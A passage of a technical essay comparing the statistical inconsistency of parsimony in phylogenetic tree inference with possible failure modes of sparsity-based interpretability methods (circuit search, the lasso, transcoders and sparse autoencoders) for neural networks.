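Each probability includes a factor of one half, because the two states are equally likely at the starting junction. The likelihood for this character is the sum, 0.0621. Su and Townsend (2015), in *Utility of characters evolving at diverse rates of evolution*, use the same kind of sum for DNA, where each junction has four possible states. Multiplying the likelihoods for all characters gives the likelihood of the tree. A likelihood that averages over unknown quantities, weighting each possibility by its probability, is called a marginal likelihood.

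The mirror-image pattern is equally probable, and together the two patterns account for the 124 characters in 1,000 that lead parsimony to the wrong tree. In a likelihood calculation, these characters are roughly what the true tree would produce.

As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood per character approaches

$$\sum_u p_u \log q_u ,$$

where $p_u$ is the true probability of pattern $u$ and $q_u$ is the probability under the candidate tree. This sum is largest when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and the true tree with the right branch lengths makes them identical. Likelihood therefore converges on the true tree unless a different tree can match the same frequencies, or come arbitrarily close. The property that rules this out is identifiability. Steel (2009), in *Can we avoid 'SIN' in the house of 'No Common Mechanism'?*, notes that identifiability is generally enough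 for consistency when all characters share one set of branch lengths.

The tree that parsimony selects, (AC)(BD), cannot match the frequencies in this example. A and C agree in only 51.6% of characters, while A agrees with B in 58% and with D in 56.4%. Let $r_{XY}$ be twice the share of characters in which species X and Y agree, minus one. In this model, $r$ multiplies along the branches that connect two species. On (AC)(BD), the paths from A to B and from C to D together use the same branches as the paths from A to D and from B to C, so $r_{AB}\,r_{CD}$ must equal $r_{AD}\,r_{BC}$ whatever the branch lengths. The true products are 0.0256 and 0.0164, and more data will make the mismatch clearer.

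Likelihood can still go wrong when data are limited. Parks and Goldman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inference of Small Trees in the Presence of Long Branches*, simulated sequences of 300 DNA positions for three species, with one long branch attached midway along the path between the other two species. Even with the correct model, likelihood often placed a very long branch at one end of that path. With four species, it joined two extremely long branches disproportionately often. These errors become rarer as the sequences get longer, whereas parsimony's error in Felsenstein's example becomes more certain.

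### How a likelihood turns back into parsimony

Branch lengths and ancestral states are nuisance parameters, unknowns that are needed to compute a likelihood but are not of interest in themselves. One can average over them or fix them at their best-fitting values. Sober uses a small example from genetics to show how much this choice can matter.

A child carries one copy of each version of a gene, G and g, and we want to know whether the mother is GG, Gg or gg. If she is Gg, the chance of a Gg child is one half, whoever the father is. If she is GG, the chance is 0, one half or 1, depending on whether the father is GG, Gg or gg. If she is gg, the chances are 1, one half and 0. Choosing the best-fitting father for each hypothesis gives GG and gg mothers a likelihood of 1 and a Gg mother only one half. But if both versions are equally common and people pair at random, averaging over fathers gives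 one half in all three cases. The child's genes are then no evidence about the mother, and the apparent evidence against Gg came from choosing a different father to suit each hypothesis.

This is more serious when each new observation adds its own unknowns. Sober imagines tossing 50 pennies once each and estimating a separate probability of heads for each penny. The best-fitting estimate is 1 for each penny that landed heads and 0 for each that landed tails. Tossing more pennies, once each, does not improve any of these estimates.

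Farris's 1973 likelihood method had the same problem. He estimated the tree together with each character's state at every junction and at every moment along the branches. Sober reports that the best tree under this method is always the most parsimonious one, and that the proof assumes very little about evolution. Each extra character adds more ancestral states to estimate, so the number of unknowns grows with the data.

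Christopher Tuffley and Mike Steel proved in 1997 that summing over ancestral states does not help if every character has its own branch lengths. This is the "no common mechanism" model. With four species and 1,000 characters, it has 5,000 parameters. A single character is enough to see how it works. A branch of zero length allows no change, and after an infinitely long branch both states are equally likely. Suppose that A and C share one state and B and D the other. The tree (AB)(CD) needs two changes to produce this, so the best fit makes two branches infinite and the rest zero, which gives a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$. The tree (AC)(BD) needs one change, and its best fit gives $\tfrac14$. In general, if characters have $r$ states and tree $T$ needs $\ell(T)$ changes to explain $k$ characters, then

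$$\log L(T)=-\big(\ell(T)+k\big)\log r .$$

Under the fitted model, the tree with the fewest changes always has the highest likelihood. In the worked case, the wrong tree needs about 56 fewer changes per 1,000 characters, so with 1,000 characters its likelihood is about $2^{56}$ times that of the true tree. Steel points out that this failure can occur even when the model is correct, because the true process, with one set of branch lengths for all characters, is a special case of the fitted model.

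An intermediate method fits ancestral states but keeps the same branch lengths for all characters. Steel describes a proof by Elchanan Mossel and colleagues that this method can converge on a star, a tree with no groupings. In 2009 it was still unknown whether it could also converge on a specific wrong tree.

Satas and colleagues found the same problem in the cancer methods they proved inconsistent. Replacing the count of corrections with a likelihood does not solve it if one maximises the likelihood over both the tree and the branch to which each mutation belongs, because the result is still a weighted count of corrections. With miss rate $\alpha$ and false-report rate $\beta$, the weights are $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ for correcting a miss and $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}$ for correcting a false report. The theorem covers all positive weights, including these, so the method remains inconsistent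 even when the error rates are known exactly.

A growing number of unknowns is a warning sign, but Steel stresses that it does not prove a method is inconsistent. If every change produces a new state, so that parallel changes cannot create false matches, likelihood is consistent even when each character has its own branch lengths. For the simplest four-state model of DNA, Steel gives a different method that converges on the true tree even when branch lengths vary in this way, though it may need an astronomical amount of data. With two states, no method can be consistent if each character can have its own branch lengths.

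Satas and colleagues speculate that averaging over mutation assignments and branch lengths would make their problem less severe, but they have not proved it, and the averaging takes a lot of computation. The result also depends on the weights used in the average. Steel discusses a Bayesian version of the no-common-mechanism model, in which every branch length for every character is drawn at random from one distribution. For the simplest models of change, this is equivalent to assuming that all branches have the same length.

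That assumption brings the error back in Felsenstein's example. On a four-species tree with five equal branches, the pattern that supports the tree is more probable than either pattern that contradicts it, and the probability of every other pattern is the same on all trees. The tree with the most supporting characters therefore has the highest likelihood, and this is the same tree that parsimony selects. Averaging fails here because the weights make long and short branches equally likely everywhere, while A and C consistently have long branches across characters.

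### The case for parsimony

Farris answered Felsenstein by arguing that consistency under a false model proves nothing about real data. On this view, an artificial example in which parsimony fails and likelihood succeeds is no reason to reject parsimony or trust likelihood. Andrew Brower, an editor of *Cladistics*, restated the argument in 2017. In *Systematics and Parsimony*, he recalls that a 2016 editorial in the journal declared that "the epistemological paradigm of this journal is parsimony". Siddall and Kluge went further in *Probabilism and Phylogenetic Inference* (1997), arguing that probabilities based on frequencies do not suit history, which consists of particular events.

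Farris was right that a consistency proof applies to real data only as far as its model fits them. But rejecting the model does not guarantee that parsimony is consistent, as Felsenstein had pointed out in 1978.

Farris later used the 1997 theorem to argue that the no-common-mechanism model, in which every character may evolve differently, is general enough to be true, which would justify parsimony as a likelihood method. Steel objects that the model has far too many parameters and ignores a likely correlation, since all characters have more opportunity to change over a long stretch of time. The Akaike information criterion, a standard way of comparing models, subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood. In the worked case with 1,000 characters, the no-common-mechanism model reaches a log-likelihood of about −1,284 on its preferred tree, compared with −2,606 for the true tree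 with five shared branch lengths. Subtracting 5,000 parameters from the first and 5 from the second gives scores of about −6,284 and −2,611. Steel cautions that the criterion may not be strictly valid when the number of parameters grows with the data, but the gap gives some idea of how much of the better fit comes from flexibility.

Parsimony also does well when the long branches really are sisters. Mark Siddall named this case the Farris zone in 1998 and showed in simulations with 1,000 DNA positions that parsimony found the right tree more often than likelihood did. *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* describes the reply by David Swofford and colleagues, who found that likelihood also recovers the tree once the sequences are long enough and attributed parsimony's advantage to its bias.

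We can see this in the worked case by giving the long branches to A and B instead. About 149 characters in 1,000 then support the true tree, and 43 support each of the others. But only 29 of the 149 come from a single change on the middle branch, while 117 come from parallel changes on the two long branches. If the middle branch has zero length, there is no real grouping to find, yet about 133 characters still group A with B. Su and Townsend therefore distinguish support for the true tree that comes from shared history from support that comes from coincidental parallel changes.

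The best practical evidence for parsimony comes from data in which change is rare. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories sequenced so many virus samples that a new one commonly differed from an earlier one by at most one mutation. The branches of the tree are then very short, and parsimony and likelihood tend to prefer the same trees. Howard-Snyder, Dumm and colleagues (2023), in *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data*, simulated the virus's evolution on parts of a tree of more than two million genomes. The true tree was rarely among the most parsimonious ones, but it usually differed from the nearest of them only in small local details. In a typical difference, the same mutation had arisen separately on two sister branches.

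The team also found more than $10^{20}$ equally most parsimonious histories for one group of 620 distinct viral sequences. They estimated confidence in each grouping by sampling from such sets and randomly adding some less parsimonious structure. On simulated data, this gave more accurate results than standard resampling or existing Bayesian software.

Tumour data offer weaker support. *DEVOLUTION* reports that parsimony and likelihood gave identical trees for 40 of 50 childhood tumours, with minor differences in the rest. This suggests that the choice of method mattered little for those tumours, but nobody knows their true trees, so both methods could have made the same errors.

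### When likelihood uses the wrong model

In 2004, Bryan Kolaczkowski and Joseph Thornton gave parsimony's defenders a better argument by simulating heterotachy, in which the rate of change at a given DNA position shifts over time. A lineage may then have a long branch for some positions and a short one for others. Standard likelihood methods fitted one set of branch lengths to all positions. When the shifts were strong enough, these methods converged on a wrong tree under conditions where parsimony found the right one. Kolaczkowski and Thornton recommended reporting both kinds of analysis and treating likelihood trees as cautiously as parsimony trees.

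Their design gave all four species the same average branch length, which removed the main source of trouble for parsimony. *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* reports simulations with unequal averages, in which the long branches were on average 4.5 times as long as the short ones. Each data set combined two blocks of 5,000 positions. In one block, the long branches were $1+\tau$ times their average length and the short ones $1-\tau$ times; in the other block, the factors were swapped. The table gives the middle-branch length at which each method found the true tree in half of the trials, so lower is better.

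| Strength of the shift ($\tau$) | Difference in rate between the blocks | Likelihood | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | about 0 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| 0.9 | 19-fold | 0.196 | 0.188 |

Heterotachy made both likelihood and parsimony less accurate, but likelihood remained more accurate than parsimony unless the shift was extreme. Its advantage was smaller when branch lengths were more similar. With long branches only twice as long as short ones, parsimony was more accurate once $\tau$ exceeded 0.5. The team estimated an average $\tau$ of 0.17 in real protein data, which would favour likelihood. That estimate was unpublished and assumed only two blocks, and the simulations covered only one form of heterotachy.

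Matthew Spencer and colleagues tested all 15 pairings of branch-length sets that each had two long and two short outer branches, and likelihood did at least as well as parsimony in most of them. When they fitted a mixture model, which allows for two sets of branch lengths, likelihood did much better than parsimony in the conditions where standard likelihood had done worse. Kolaczkowski and Thornton had themselves proposed a model of this kind.

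Beyond the simulations, *Phylogeny of Mixture Models* proves that when data come from certain mixtures of two sets of branch lengths on one tree, the single tree with the highest likelihood is a different one. A richer model does not always solve this. Steel describes mixtures in which two different trees produce exactly the same pattern frequencies, so no method could tell them apart even with unlimited data. If rates can vary across characters with few enough restrictions, every tree for a given set of species can produce the same frequencies. These coincidences matter little in practice if they require very special parameter values, but whether they do has to be checked for each model.

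Likelihood can also fail when biologists pool genes that have different family trees. Rickert, Fan and Hahn (2025), in *Inconsistency of parsimony under the multispecies coalescent*, cite simulations with four species in which pooled likelihood is inconsistent for some branch lengths. With such data, if every mutation occurs at a new position, parsimony can be inconsistent only if the rooted tree has at least five species. Gaps in the sequences can also make likelihood inconsistent. *Standard maximum likelihood analyses of alignments with gaps can be statistically inconsistent* concludes that the known guarantees hold only under very restrictive conditions, including evolution without insertions or deletions.

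### What parsimony takes for granted

Some defenders of parsimony say it assumes only that species descend from common ancestors with modification. Sober has long argued that parsimony counts as evidence only under assumptions about the process that produced the data. A count of changes can favour one tree over another only if those changes would be less probable on the rival tree, and whether they would be depends on how evolution works.

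It is harder to say exactly what parsimony assumes. Sober defines an assumption of parsimony as something that must be true for the method to be legitimate, and he explores the idea that it is legitimate when it ranks trees in the same order as likelihood. The two rankings agree under the no-common-mechanism model, so anything parsimony assumes must follow from that model. The model allows frequent change, so parsimony does not assume that change is rare, although rarity may be one condition under which the method works. Parsimony may assume that natural selection does not favour one state over another, but Sober leaves this open.

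Sober's standard is weaker than Felsenstein's, because the ranking it relies on can converge on the wrong tree. He accepts this because he does not think a method must be consistent to be legitimate. He also notes that the 1997 theorem uses best-fitting branch lengths, and that parsimony's assumptions might look different if one averaged over branch lengths instead.

Researchers working with other kinds of data can take two practical lessons from the dispute. The first is to average over nuisance parameters where possible, especially those whose number grows with the data, using weights they have some independent reason to believe. The second is to check the model, because averaging within a wrong model can give the same wrong answer as parsimony. Sober suggests scoring each tree under several models of change, from simple to complex, and putting more trust in a tree that scores best under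 many of them.

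## What would the same failure look like in a neural network?

No published work appears to apply Felsenstein's result to circuits, so the claim that it carries over still needs an argument. Networks have no branches, and his inequality has no direct counterpart in them. But parsimony fails on trees because it counts two separate changes as one when one is the simpler explanation, and that problem might carry over. A method that looks for few edges or few active latents could make the same kind of mistake, and more prompts would not necessarily correct it.

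### Matching the terms

| Evolutionary trees | Circuits | Sparse latents |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate tree | Candidate circuit | Candidate dictionary of latents |
| Character | Prompt, with or without an intervention on the model | Activity at one place in the model on one input |
| Number of changes | Number of edges | Number of active latents |
| True tree | The mechanism behind the behaviour | The features the model really uses |

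The analogy with parsimony is looser for circuits than for latents. A parsimony score adds up changes over all the characters, so it grows with the data, and the method minimizes only that score. An edge count is a single number for the whole circuit, and the search balances it against a separate measure of fit. L0 is closer to the parsimony score because each new input adds its own active latents.

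To say what inconsistency means here, we need to know what a circuit search would return with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the real one, such as what the output would be if a given head's signal were zero. If $q(M)$ is the real model's answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ measures the difference, the explanation's expected error is

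$$R(e)=\mathbb E_q\big[D\big(q(M),S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Circuit faithfulness is a special case in which the researcher always asks what happens after ablating everything outside the circuit. A search that also favours small circuits minimises something like $R(e)+\lambda|e|$, where $|e|$ is the number of edges. The search can only estimate $R(e)$ from a finite set of prompts. The estimate becomes exact with unlimited data, and the method is inconsistent if, even then, the explanation with the lowest total is not the mechanism.

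The choice of penalty $\lambda$ affects whether more data can overcome the preference for simplicity. In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard way of choosing between statistical models, the penalty shrinks relative to the evidence as data accumulate, so the choice eventually depends on fit. In ACDC, the threshold $\tau$ stays where the researcher set it. Running ACDC on a million prompts instead of a hundred gives a better estimate of the KL divergence but doesn't weaken the preference for few edges.

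### Other ways for a circuit to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people when its brain scans were put through a standard analysis. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which are listed in the first four rows below.

| Failure | What has gone wrong | Effect of more data of the same kind |
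|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on which prompts, seeds or settings the researcher happened to use | The error shrinks |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed form fits badly | The bad fit becomes clearer |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The tie remains |
| Wrong quantity | The measurement does not bear on the claim, as when someone shows that a model's activity encodes a concept and concludes that the model uses it | The irrelevant number becomes more precise |
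| Inconsistency | The method's objective ranks a wrong explanation above the mechanism | The wrong answer becomes more certain |

The paper does not list inconsistency separately, because it defines the ideal explanation as the one with the lowest expected error. Adding a penalty for size changes what the method minimises, so the explanation it selects can differ from the ideal one.

Researchers have mostly documented estimation error. *Certified Circuits* (2026), for instance, reports that swapping the example inputs for others with the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. This error is visible because two runs disagree. An inconsistent method would give the same wrong circuit on both runs, so checking that a circuit is stable does not rule out inconsistency. Misspecification, which would occur if the circuit hypothesis were false for some behaviour, is also visible,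 as a poor fit.

Non-identifiability is harder to separate from inconsistency. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a version of Wang and colleagues' two-pathway case in which both occur. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either is 1. With zero ablation, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between {A} and {B}, which are the same size, and the paper uses the example to show that minimality cannot restore identifiability.

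But the preference does rule out {A, B}, the actual mechanism, at any penalty above zero and with any number of prompts. If the route through B needed one more edge than the route through A, there would be no tie, and the search would return A alone every time. This is a simple case of a positively misleading method.

The researcher can expose the mistake by setting B to 1 while $X$ is 0. The model then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0. Once the search includes tests like this for both components, {A, B} is the only circuit without errors, and the search selects it as long as the penalty for the extra component is smaller than the error that component removes.

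### The lasso's inert variable

The nearest proven result comes from regression. The lasso predicts a quantity $y$ from a weighted sum of other variables, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and people commonly interpret the remaining variables as the ones that matter. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when that interpretation is reliable with unlimited data.

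Their answer is the irrepresentable condition. Take a variable that has no effect on $y$ and predict it from the variables that do. Add up the coefficients, flipping the sign of any whose variable has a negative effect on $y$. The total must lie between −1 and 1. In matrix form,

$$\big|C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_1)\big|<1,$$

where $C_{11}$ holds the covariances among the relevant variables, $C_{21}$ those between the irrelevant and the relevant ones, and $\beta_1$ the true weights of the relevant ones. If the number of variables is fixed and the condition holds with some margin, a suitable penalty selects the right variables with a probability that approaches 1. If it fails, no choice of penalty gives that guarantee.

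For an example, let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $e$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$y=x_1+x_2,\qquad x_3=\tfrac23x_1+\tfrac23x_2+\tfrac13e .$$

We can think of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the outputs of two components that a later component adds together. A third component, $x_3$, reads both of them along with an unrelated signal, but nothing downstream uses it. The coefficients of $x_3$ on the relevant variables add up to $\tfrac43$, so the condition fails. With unlimited data, the lasso minimises

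$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2-w_3x_3)^2\big]+\lambda\big(|w_1|+|w_2|+|w_3|\big).$$

The true weights are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering $w_1$ and $w_2$ by $\tfrac23t$ each and raising $w_3$ by $t$ changes the prediction by only $\tfrac13te$, which adds $t^2/18$ to the first term. It also reduces the sum of the weights by $\tfrac43t-t=\tfrac13t$, which lowers the penalty by $\lambda t/3$. For small $t$ this decrease is larger than the increase in the first term, so some weight moves to the inert variable for any $\lambda>0$. The best value is $t=3\lambda$. The penalty also shrinks $w_1$ and $w_2$ by a further $\lambda$ each, which gives $w_1=w_2=1-3\lambda$ and $w_3=3\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to one third.

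| $\lambda$ | $w_1$ and $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Variance of $y$ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 76% |

For $\lambda$ between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac43$, only $x_3$ has a nonzero weight, and above that every weight is zero. The inert variable $x_3$ outlasts the others because it carries most of the information in both of them. With its best weight and no penalty, it accounts for 89% of the variance of $y$ on its own, while $x_1$ accounts for 50%. These figures don't depend on a sample, so collecting more data cannot change them.

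An intervention does expose the error. If we set $x_3$ to a new value and leave $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone, the fitted equation predicts that $y$ will rise by 0.3 for each unit increase in $x_3$ at $\lambda=0.1$, and by 0.83 at $\lambda=0.5$, but $y$ does not change. The regression could not detect this because, in the recorded data, only $e$ made $x_3$ vary separately from the variables it tracks.

Correlation alone is not enough to make the lasso select the wrong variable. If $y$ were $x_2-x_1$, the coefficients in the condition would cancel and the lasso could drop $x_3$. Zhao and Yu simulated both situations with noise and 1,000 observations. With true weights of 2 and 3, the lasso selected $x_3$ first and never dropped it, but with weights of −2 and 3, a suitable penalty removed it.

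They also measured how often the condition holds by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each combination of sizes. It always held with 8 variables, one of which mattered. It held 1.3% of the time with 32 variables, 16 of which mattered, and never with 256 variables, 64 of which mattered. Random matrices are a poor guide to how the activity of a trained network correlates, so these rates don't transfer, but they show that the condition can't be assumed to hold when many variables matter.

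The lasso also has one advantage over parsimony. If the penalty shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, the weights in this example converge to 1, 1 and 0. The list of selected variables may still be wrong, but the predictions, including those about interventions, become correct. With a fixed penalty, the lasso converges to a particular wrong equation, which is closer to Felsenstein's case.

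### Would counting fix it?

Zhao and Yu trace the failure to shrinkage. The penalty shrinks the weights on the true variables too much, and a correlated variable enters the model to compensate. They suggest a penalty that behaves more like a plain count of variables. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) recounts a similar shift in the design of sparse autoencoders. The lasso theorem does not apply directly to later designs such as TopK and JumpReLU.

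Penalizing the number of variables instead of the size of their weights avoids the shrinkage, but it can still give the wrong answer. Suppose that each variable in the example adds a flat penalty of $\lambda$, whatever its weight. Using $x_1$ and $x_2$ adds $2\lambda$ and leaves no error. Using $x_3$ alone adds $\lambda$ and leaves an error term of $\tfrac19$. The method therefore selects the inert variable $x_3$ when $\lambda$ is between $\tfrac19$ and $\tfrac89$, and the empty model when $\lambda$ is higher. Zhao and Yu note that choosing among all subsets with BIC is always consistent. This is because BIC's penalty shrinks, as described above, whereas most circuit methods keep theirs fixed.

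A fixed limit on the number of variables has a similar weakness. If the researcher allows two, the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is correct. If the researcher allows only one, the best choice is $x_3$, so the circuit contains none of the mechanism, rather than part of it as one might expect.

### CircuitLasso

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the lasso to find circuits. Its method, CircuitLasso, records the activity of a model's components on many prompts and predicts each component's activity from that of earlier ones. Each non-zero weight becomes an edge, and the order of the layers determines its direction. The method needs no interventions or gradients, so it takes little enough compute to run on SAE latents, even with 32,768 per layer in the GPT-2 small experiments.

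The usual theorems on when a linear causal model recovers the right circuit require that no relevant component is missing, that the noise has a suitable form and that the relationships are linear. Yin and colleagues say that these conditions hold only approximately, at best, in a language model, and they do not rely on the theorems. They describe their goal as a "dependency skeleton", a map of which components influence which others. But they assert that the lasso still finds the right connections, "up to constants", when the linear model is moderately wrong. That would need something like the irrepresentable condition, which they do not mention when discussing their assumptions.

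They also argue that the penalty filters out weak dependencies and so leaves a conservative map of the strong ones. The worked example is a counterexample, since of the three variables, the inert one has the strongest correlation with $y$. Transformers may well contain many such variables, because every component writes to the same residual stream and later components can carry copies or mixtures of what earlier ones wrote.

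The benchmark results are more reassuring than the theory. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Over 16 synthetic cases and one version of the indirect-object task, CircuitLasso got an average of 3.16 edges wrong, compared with 2.98 for a refined form of attribution patching that took three times as long. In the synthetic cases, CircuitLasso missed an average of 1.90 true edges and added only 0.44 false ones. All the false edges came from two cases, and the attribution method, which does use signals from altered prompts, added the same number in each. So there is no sign that the lack of interventions misled CircuitLasso on these models. However, the true circuits had only two to eight edges, and the condition is easiest to satisfy when few variables matter.

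Yin and colleagues ran the method on GPT-2 small with 8,551 sentences from a grammaticality dataset, and at least one edge in the resulting circuits looks like the inert variable. It connects a latent for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a latent for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call the connection spurious and suspect that the two concepts often appear in the same sentences.

Removing the hunger latent inside GPT-2 and watching the other latent would test the edge. The paper's edge ablations instead set a weight to zero in the fitted equations. This shows what the regression relies on, but GPT-2 could behave differently. The team also removed whole latents from GPT-2 itself, and by that measure the paper's circuits were about as faithful and complete as those from an intervention-based method.

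### Sparse replacements for a layer

The lasso example has only three variables and no network. Two toy experiments on transcoders come closer to the neural network case. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it models a computation and not just the activity at one point in the network.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. On random inputs, the transcoder learned the same method, with one latent for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with the first three numbers equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed an extra latent that recognised this specific input and produced the entire output for it.

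Nothing in the network corresponds to the special latent, but using it reduces the number of active latents. It represents the repeated input alone, while a faithful representation takes three. Olah found that whether such latents formed depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strongly the training favoured sparsity. More data from the same source would repeat the input just as often. This is similar to what happens with parallel changes on a tree.

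Olah could mostly remove the error by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He describes the note as very preliminary, and he created the repeated input himself.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a network whose weights the team set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each true or false, and outputs true if the first two differ from each other and the last two differ from each other. The first layer tests each pair, and the second layer combines the results. The team then trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can write to its own layer and all later layers. They trained it on all 16 possible inputs, so there was no sampling error.

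The transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but got the mechanism wrong. It used no latents in the second layer, and eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. This implied that the second layer does not use the first layer's results, but cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network. Transcoders trained separately for each layer found the two-step circuit.

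A longer online account of the work attributes this to how the penalty is calculated. Once a latent is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Writing equally strongly to $N$ layers multiplies the penalty by about $\sqrt N$, while using a separate latent in each layer would multiply it by about $N$.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the objective ranks the lookup table highest. A simple count of active units suggests that the true circuit should incur a smaller penalty. Each pair differs half the time, so on average one first-layer neuron is active, and the second-layer neuron is active on a quarter of the inputs. That makes 1.25 active neurons per input, while the lookup table used about two latents. The count is inconclusive because the actual penalty also depends on how strongly each latent writes, but training may have stopped at a good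 enough solution rather than the best one. The experiment shows that complete data and perfect reconstruction don't guarantee the right circuit, which is a weaker conclusion than that the method is inconsistent.

The team looked for the same tendency in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tools produced different explanations of how the model completes a well-known software licence. The separate transcoders pointed to a general mechanism for lists of verbs plus some memorisation, while the cross-layer one pointed to memorisation alone. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the team acknowledges that the cross-layer explanation may be correct here.

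### Where the comparison breaks down

An auditor with full access to a model can read every weight and set any component to any value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this as an advantage over other sciences; a biologist, for example, cannot rerun evolution with one branch removed. The advantage is decisive in the lasso example. ACDC removes edges and measures how the output changes, so it would discard $x_3$ immediately.

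But access helps only if researchers choose the right interventions. Ablating everything outside {A}, for example, leaves the two-pathway error in place. The right intervention was obvious there because the network had two components. In a large model, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it. The weights are a complete and exact description of the model, but nobody can read that description, and the errors discussed here arise when someone shortens it.

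The data also differ. Nature fixes how often each pattern of characters occurs, but a researcher chooses the prompts. For a circuit, "unlimited data" means unlimited prompts from the chosen source, and changing the source can remove the error. Deleting the duplicates, for example, would remove what causes Olah's special latent to form. One reader of the cross-layer transcoder work suggested testing it on inputs between true and false, where a lookup table would probably behave differently from the real network.

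The deepest difference between the two cases is that species have one true history, while a network can be described correctly at several levels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a family of methods that align a low-level model, the network, with a high-level symbolic one. In the hand-built example, both the two-step circuit and the lookup table output true when both pairs differ. The two explanations differ only in what they say the second layer does.

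*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network has no single correct explanation. It argues that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed form of the explanation and the measure of error, the model determines which explanation is best. A circuit method can then be inconsistent for one purpose and adequate for another. An auditor who only needs to predict the hand-built network's answers on its 16 inputs can use the lookup table, but the table would give the wrong answer to an auditor who needs to know whether the network works out an intermediate result before answering.

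## Do sparse autoencoders settle on the wrong features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn the wrong features if it is limited to too few latents per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves that, for a simple kind of SAE, this limit makes the training objective score a wrong dictionary above the correct one, however much data there is. There was no such proof for the transcoder experiments. The evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody has a list of the features those models use.

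Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and accept some loss of accuracy in return for a shorter description. This assumes that a lower L0 leaves out some features but doesn't change what the remaining latents represent.

### An SAE that starts at the right answer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the assumption on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Their smallest simulation has five features, which are directions at right angles to one another. The activity vector for each input is the sum of the features active on that input. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of active features per input, is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

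An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The team then set L0 to 1.8, which is possible because a BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average L0 over a batch of inputs. They started this SAE at the correct solution, so a bad starting point could not explain any errors. Training moved it away from that solution by adding a positive component of the first feature to each of the latents for the other four. Those four latents did not pick up components of one another's features.

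When the team made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative component of the first feature instead. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them. The mixing got worse as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features. Negative mixing may be a particular problem in language models because most topics rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

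A larger simulation had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, some latents mixed features together, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was affected. Setting L0 too high also caused errors in this simulation, but did less damage than setting it too low.

The team also built an SAE by hand from the 50 true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong latents reached 2.73. The correct SAE has to leave out about six active features per input. The trained SAE's mixed latents recover part of what is missing because the features are correlated.

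### Why more data does not help

The first of the paper's two theorems about low L0 covers two features and a dictionary of two latents, where only one latent can be active at a time. If the features sometimes occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error has a latent that mixes them.

Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The correct dictionary has an error of 1 whenever both are present, because it can represent only one of them, so its average error is 0.4. If the first latent is instead a 60:40 mixture of the two features, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, which gives an average of 0.154. Another wrong dictionary, with one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of the two, has no error on these inputs.

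The second theorem covers any number of features. It concerns inputs on which latent $i$ is active while feature $j$ is present but left out because the limit has been reached. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If we start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected error $\mathcal L$ changes at the rate

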